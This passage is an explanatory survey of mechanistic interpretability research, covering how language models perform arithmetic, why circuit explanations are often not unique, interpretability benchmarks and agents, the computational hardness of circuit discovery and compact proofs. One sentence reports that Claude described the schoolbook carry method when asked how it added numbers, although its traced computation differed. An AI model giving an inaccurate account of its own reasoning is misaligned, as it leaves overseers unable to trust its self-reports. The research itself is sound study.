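Lindsey and colleagues used the sparse features of a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, without starting from a formula for numbers. The resulting graph contained two parallel paths. One combined features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to give a sum near 92. The other combined features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95.

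Neither path has to find the exact answer by itself. If the approximate path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, and the other path finds that the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. This differs from the method children learn, which is to add the last digits and carry a 1, although Claude described that method when asked how it had found the answer.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. The prompts were short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations and, in Llama 3 8B, numbers up to 1,000. They first found a circuit, or subnetwork, by replacing the activation of one component at a time with its value from a different problem. When everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation, Llama 3 8B kept 96% of its performance,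 measured by the score of the right answer.

The later feed-forward layers supplied the answer, and only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each were necessary. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the answers in that range. The researchers wrote down several types of simple rule like this and counted a neuron as following a rule if its activity overlapped with the rule's pattern by more than 60%. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule.

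They also switched off the neurons for one rule at a time and compared the effect on sums that the rule covers with the effect on other sums. They conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics", whose small contributions combine to produce the right answer, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

A rule can meet the 60% threshold and still be wrong about much of what a neuron does. Accurate labels for neurons also don't show that the neurons work independently. A list of when each gear tooth in a mechanical calculator touches another would also contain many narrow rules, even though the gears work together.

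### Months, weekdays and 28 neurons

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connected single neurons to the periodic number code. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Language models represent months and weekdays in circles, so the obvious hypothesis is that the model moves six steps around the circle of months, as a small network trained on modular addition might.

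Feucht and colleagues found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They used distributed alignment search to locate the starting month and the number of months to add, with over 95% accuracy, in the activations entering the feed-forward sublayer of layer 18. After that sublayer, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and information about the answer had appeared. But the circle of months was not detectable at the final token until layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the answer.

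They then swapped activations between different kinds of question. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". On such swaps, the model was about as accurate as it normally is with months. Copying from the months question into a sum made the model answer 14, which a rotation around 12 months could not explain. When the model got a question wrong, this kind of swap showed in 63% of cases that it had still computed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. It seems to have failed later, when converting the number to a month.

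Only 28 neurons in that feed-forward layer, about 0.2% of the total, wrote strongly to the directions that encode the sum. Setting these 28 to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead reduced it only to 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On questions about times of day, one period-5 neuron multiplies two signals: one that the starting hour is a multiple of five, and one that the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. By itself, this neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but each neuron in the group also writes a vector in the plane of the period-5 circle, and these vectors add up to one that points to the right answer on that circle.

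Switching off the two neurons with a period of 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. Longer periods distinguish distant numbers well but adjacent ones poorly, so the short periods help separate the answer from the numbers next to it.

The circles don't fully explain the model's answers. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal to change an answer by moving the model's activations around the circles. They also studied only one model and did not analyse how it converts the sum to a month.

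### Which accounts conflict?

The helix and the two paths in Claude probably describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels. A feature for "ends in 5" marks one position on a period-10 circle, and a feature for "near 92" marks a stretch of a longer circle or a line. Lindsey and colleagues may have seen separate features instead of circles because the transcoder's training penalises activating many features, which favours one feature for a particular pair of last digits. But Claude and Llama are different models, so this remains a conjecture. Fitting a transcoder to layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B would test it. If features such as "6 plus 9" appeared there, and the 28 neurons produced them, the table lookup would be a description of the rotating code, not a different mechanism.

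Nikankin and colleagues disagree more substantially with Kantamneni and Tegmark. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. Both found that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the computation, and they mainly disagree about whether these neurons form a single system. The Llama results suggest that they do, at least for addition, because the same 28 neurons are used for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and because neurons with the same period combine to encode one value. But Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The helix also fit several tasks other than addition poorly, so the rest of arithmetic may well be more like a bag of heuristics.

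One experiment could decide whether, in addition, later layers read only the period-10 circle or each neuron separately supports its own set of answers. Suppose three neurons write to the circle in directions 120 degrees apart. Raising their activations by the same amount leaves the sum of their vectors on the circle unchanged. If later layers read only the circle, the model's answer should stay the same. Otherwise, the answer probabilities should change, most of all for the numbers those neurons favour.

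Researchers have not yet settled whether language models combine the two numbers using Clock, Pizza or something else. In Llama, the starting month and the number to add occupy separate parts of the activation before layer 18. Many of the neurons multiply a signal from one by a signal from the other, which is closer to Clock. For plain sums, however, the two numbers are harder to separate, and in all 28 neurons, each of the multiplied signals depends on both numbers.

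A researcher could adapt Zhong and colleagues' test to distinguish Pizza from Clock by keeping only the period-10 part of the code for each number and measuring how strongly the model encodes the last digit of the sum. Under Pizza, this signal should almost vanish when the last digits are five apart, as in 32 + 47, because they lie on opposite sides of the circle. Under Clock, it should be as strong as for any other pair.

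## When either strategy gives an explanation one can rely on

Several of the accounts of addition in language models may be correct at once. Before relying on any explanation, it helps to know how many other explanations would have passed the same tests, and whether the method used to reach it gives the right answer in cases where the answer is already known.

### How many explanations does one network have?

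If a network is small enough, a computer can check every candidate explanation of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues did this for small feed-forward networks that compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. For "where-then-what", which is close to the approximation-first strategy, they interpreted the units of each subnetwork as logic gates. For "what-then-where", which is close to the hypothesis-first strategy, they accepted only algorithms with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

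Neither procedure gave a unique answer. Several subnetworks could each do the task alone, and a single subnetwork could have several interpretations. Several algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and the same algorithm could match different parts of one network.

A network can contain several subnetworks that each do the same task. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of p and q is true. Hidden units A₁ and A₂ both switch on when p is true and q is false, while B₁ and B₂ both switch on when q is true and p is false. The network answers True if any of the four is on. A subnetwork then gives the right answer to every input as long as it keeps at least one A unit and at least one B unit. It can keep the first unit of each pair, the second, or both, so 3 × 3 = 9 subnetworks can do the task.

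Each unit is either on or off, and the researcher has to decide whether "on" means true or false. If "on" means true, A₁ computes "p and not q", B₁ computes "q and not p", and the output is an OR gate. If "on" means false, A₁ computes "q or not p", B₁ computes "p or not q", and the output is a NAND gate, which is true unless both its inputs are true. A subnetwork with two units has four interpretations, and the nine subnetworks have 64 in total.

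Many of these differences are harmless. Swapping the meanings of "on" and "off" changes the notation but not the predicted result of any intervention. The choice between subnetworks matters more. Someone who finds that A₁ and B₁ compute XOR would be wrong to predict that the network will fail without them, because A₂ and B₂ can also do the task. Researchers should therefore test both what a circuit does by itself and what the network does without it, as Gao and colleagues did with their weight-sparse models.

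Explanations can also differ because they describe the same mechanism in different terms, as the rival accounts of group multiplication partly did. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One could require only that it predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. People who want a single explanation, perhaps because they would not feel they understood the network without one, need stricter criteria.

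This reply works when the explanations predict the same result for every intervention. It doesn't work for the four algorithms that Wu and colleagues tested on Alpaca, which all gave the right answers but predicted different results from a swap. It also doesn't help when many algorithms fit only because the alignment map is flexible enough to fit any algorithm.

The same problem arises with language models, although nobody can list every candidate explanation of one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls it perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because one behaviour can have several different circuit descriptions depending on how the researcher does the analysis. For example, the researcher has to decide whether the smallest unit is a neuron or an attention head, and usually assumes that each unit performs only one operation. Repeating the analysis with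 different choices would show which parts of the result depend on those choices.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Researchers can check a method by trying it on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it accurately. They simulated it as it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

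Electrical engineers know exactly how a microprocessor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and activates the parts that carry it out, such as an adder built from logic gates. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal any of this.

The first experiment disabled one transistor at a time. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. The remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games. But these transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

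"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also shows five transistors whose activity was strongly related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none is directly involved in setting that brightness. Their activity and the picture probably both varied between stages of the game. A probe for brightness could have been misled by the same correlation.

In another test, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some closely followed the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables in the processor, but finding them reveals little about how it executes a program. Sparse features could have the same limitation, even if each one stands for something real.

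Jonas and Kording call their use of these methods naive. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a game. Interpretability researchers can arrange such repetition more easily, for example by giving a model hundreds of sentences that all require the same step.

Jonas and Kording had the exact digital circuit throughout, which is the best result the approximation-first strategy could produce when it converts a network into logic gates. Even with perfect fidelity, someone still has to work out what the circuit does, and the statistical methods came nowhere near an answer. Jonas and Kording think that testing the right structure would be fairly easy once someone had guessed it. For instance, someone who understood binary numbers might be able to look for an adder. This favours the hypothesis-first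 strategy, but they warn that guessing may never succeed if the system isn't simple, because there are so many possible models.

### Transformers with known programs

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformers that allow a similar test, but their weights look quite unlike trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small, more realistic transformers, 84 of them based on compiled programs. Training makes interchange interventions have the same effect in the new network as in the compiled one, and penalises any influence from components outside the intended circuit.

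The benchmark compared several automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC goes through the network's connections one at a time and permanently removes any whose absence makes little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. ACDC was substantially better than subnetwork probing at finding the true circuits. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, and it takes much less computation because it estimates the importance of all the connections from gradients instead of testing each one separately.

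Each of these networks runs one small algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large model, as *InterpBench* points out, but success on them does not guarantee that it will. Training the networks to respond to interventions in the intended way may also favour methods that rely on interventions.

MIB, a 2025 benchmark, scores a circuit on two measures of how faithfully it reproduces the full model, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). Such measures don't require knowing the true circuit. But all nine subnetworks in the XOR example reproduce the network perfectly, so these measures can't show that a circuit is the only one that does so, or that the network depends on it.

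### Can an agent work out what each part does?

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what its parts do. Khan and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, AgenticInterpBench, from the 84 *InterpBench* networks based on compiled programs. They used the original programs to label each of the circuits' 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. For example, one network calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, so for the sequence "c", "x", "a" it outputs 0, ½ and ⅓. A feed-forward layer detects each x, and an attention head in the next layer computes the fraction.

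The agents were language models that could write and run code. They received the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, an agent first examined the activations and proposed a role, then designed an intervention to test it. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried again, up to three times in total. The results depended on which model ran the agent:

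| Model | Correct role labels | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The figures for role labels are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same label. An agent that always chose that label would be right 44% of the time. The agents' written descriptions of individual components scored at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

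When Khan and colleagues examined 17 components in detail, the three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from what they had observed. The agents went wrong later, when they planned a test that didn't fully check the hypothesis or wrote code that failed. One agent, for instance, guessed that a layer combined information from earlier tokens to detect spam, but planned a test that didn't check the part about earlier tokens.

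An agent can also describe a task correctly without learning anything about the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it to follow these steps. It described the task correctly as often as their own agent using the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

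In a final test, the agents had to explain ten components that another team had identified while studying how Llama 3 8B adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at describing tasks on the benchmark, described only one. It often saw the answer in a component's output and concluded that the component caused it, although interventions showed that the component had little effect. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that success on small networks with known programs may not carry over to a real language model.

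### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even a method that recovers known circuits in small networks may take too long on large ones. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers. Counting each as one unit gives 2¹⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, possible subnetworks, far too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer method could always find the right subnetwork in reasonable time. They considered ordinary feed-forward networks, which also form part of a transformer, and treated each neuron as a unit.

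In their basic problem, we are given a network M, an input x and a maximum size u, and must find a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), if one exists. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

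If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposal may be impractical. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still. They obtained similar results for other things a researcher might want:

| What the researcher wants to find | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output by itself | Hard | Harder still |
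| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that transfers another input's answer when we copy their activations | Hard | Hard |
| A small set that overlaps with every circuit able to do the task | Hard | Hard |
| A circuit of any size that does the task, and one neuron it can't do without | Efficient | Unknown |
| Neurons active on one group of inputs but not on another | Efficient | Unknown |

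The search is still difficult when restricted to shallow networks. For the hard problems of finding small sets of neurons, accepting a few more neurons than the minimum doesn't remove the difficulty either. Counting all the circuits that can do a task is also intractable, so a researcher can't expect to prove by enumeration that a circuit in a large network is the only one.

The last row of the table helps explain why researchers so often report neurons that respond to a particular concept. Such neurons are easy to find, but they may reveal little about the mechanism, as the microprocessor's "brightness" transistors show.

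Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit in the fifth row quasi-minimal. To find one, we can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit is what we had just before the last removal, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. In the XOR example, suppose that p is true and q is false, so the right answer is True. If we remove B₁, B₂, A₁ and A₂ in that order, the answer changes only at the last step, and the circuit is A₂ alone. If we start with A₁ and A₂ instead, the answer changes at the second step, and the circuit is A₂, B₁ and B₂, even though B₁ and B₂ are useless on this input. Either order takes at most one run per neuron.

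The example also shows that an explanation can work for known inputs without working for all inputs. A₂ alone gives the right answer here but the wrong one when p is false and q is true. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why Friedman and colleagues' simplified models matched the originals on familiar inputs but not on new ones. The theorems are consistent with that result, but they don't show that computational difficulty caused the mismatch on new inputs.

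ACDC also removes components one at a time, and it runs fairly quickly, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it in effect looks for quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why its results are often useful, yet may include unnecessary components, fail on other inputs and change with the settings. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, a newer method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it considers. This speed is useful in practice, but no method this fast can find the smallest circuit in every network if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

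The theorems describe the worst case across every network, including networks that someone could build to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks may be much easier. Satisfiability, the general version of the 2-SAT problem that Palumbo and colleagues' network solved, is also NP-complete, yet programs solve many large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate a search for a circuit on known inputs into a satisfiability problem and use those programs. They say trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it because existing methods often disagree.

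Researchers also rarely need an exact solution and usually accept a circuit whose output is close to the model's. Adolfi and colleagues leave the effect of this approximation for later work. The theorems therefore don't rule out finding useful circuits, but they do mean that a claim to have found the smallest circuit, or every circuit, needs more support than the output of a fast search.

With the hypothesis-first strategy, a researcher who proposes a specific circuit doesn't have to search for one, and can test the proposal on known inputs with ordinary runs of the network. But a correct result on those inputs doesn't establish that the circuit works on all the others.

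### Shorter proofs from better explanations

If we understand how a network works, we can write a proof that covers every input without running the network on each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to measure the quality of explanations. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof that the network reaches a given accuracy.

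In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layers, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input (20, 18, 5, 19), the head therefore puts about 73% of its attention on 20, 21% on 19, 6% on 18 and almost none on 5. This raises the score for 20 the most, so the network gives the right answer.

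A proof in this framework consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this type, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the program needs.

The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. The next program separates what the head attends to, what it copies, and what reaches the output without passing through the head. Because attention takes a weighted average, this program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. To cover (20, 18, 5, 19), for example, it checks inputs that end in 19 and otherwise contain only 20, 19 and either 18 or 5. Attention depends almost entirely on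 the size of the number, so other programs also group many small numbers together.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Check simplified inputs | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers we would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were correct. Without any explanation, we need 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. Separating the parts of the network makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The full explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but lowers the guarantee to 70%. Some of the shorter proofs guaranteed only 28%, and a few guaranteed almost nothing.

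The guarantees are lower than the real accuracy because a proof must hold even in the worst case for whatever it leaves out. Other tests replace the unexplained parts of a network with averages or with values from random inputs. Gross and colleagues instead set them to the values that would lower accuracy most. An explanation that passes this severe test holds on every input it covers, including unusual ones.

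Explanations closer to the truth also gave better guarantees at the same length. Some of the proofs assume that a single pattern determines the attention scores, with larger numbers getting more attention whatever the last number is. On average, this pattern was about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. The guarantee tended to be higher in the networks where the pattern dominated most, although in the clearest case its dominance explained only about 40% of the variation.

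A good explanation can have a weak guarantee if the proof is clumsy. When Gross and colleagues left out one trick for adding up two quantities, the guarantee of the shortest proof in the table fell from 70% to 35%. The trick splits one quantity into its average and a small remainder, so less is lost when the program considers the worst case of each term separately. They justify it by pointing to parts of the network that barely vary, so the improvement came partly from understanding the network and partly from better mathematics.

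### Noise that nobody can explain

The biggest obstacle that Gross and colleagues identify is noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network that usually cancel out. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each contribute either +0.01 or −0.01 to an output score. If the signs are random, the size of the total will typically be about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. In the worst case, when all the signs agree, it is 100. If the correct answer leads by 10 points, the noise is very unlikely to change the network's answer, but a proof that has to cover the worst case can't rule that out.

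The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying four matrices. A simple pattern approximates each matrix well, and also their product. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the four separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. The only way they knew to avoid this was to multiply out the full matrices, which the explanation should have made unnecessary.

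They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up, beyond the fact that they are random. If so, compact proofs will be much harder to find for deeper networks, even where people understand the main mechanism well. They suggest, as one alternative, estimating what typically happens instead of proving a bound on the worst case. That would be easier but would give up the protection against unusual inputs that makes a proof attractive.

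The transformers were tiny, and the proofs led to no new kind of insight about them. The strategy has since worked on a harder case, group multiplication, where the combined account also passed a test based on proof length. Both studies used models far simpler than a language model.

### Facts that don't compress

Proof length also helps in thinking about Lillicrap and Kording's argument that arbitrary details do not compress. Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of a million people, and the dates follow no pattern. Each birthday has 365 possibilities, so recording one takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, and recording them all takes about 8.5 million bits, or one megabyte. A few special lists might have a shorter code, but there are not enough short codes to distinguish all the possible lists.

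This limits both strategies. A candidate algorithm might correctly describe the model as finding the person's name and looking up the date, but it can't predict any date without the list. An approximating function would also have to contain the list, or it would get most of the birthdays wrong. No choice of the constant λ in the fitting problem gives a function that is both short and faithful. Researchers can understand how such a model retrieves a fact without having a short description of everything it will output.

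An explanation of the retrieval mechanism would still save a great deal of work when a question combines several facts. Without one, someone who wanted to prove that the model can always tell which of two people has the earlier birthday in the year would have to test every pair, and a million people form about 500 billion pairs. If they knew that the model looks up the two dates separately and then compares them, they could check the lookup for each of the million people and the comparison for each of the 133,225 possible pairs of dates, provided that noise in the rest of the network did not invalidate the proof.
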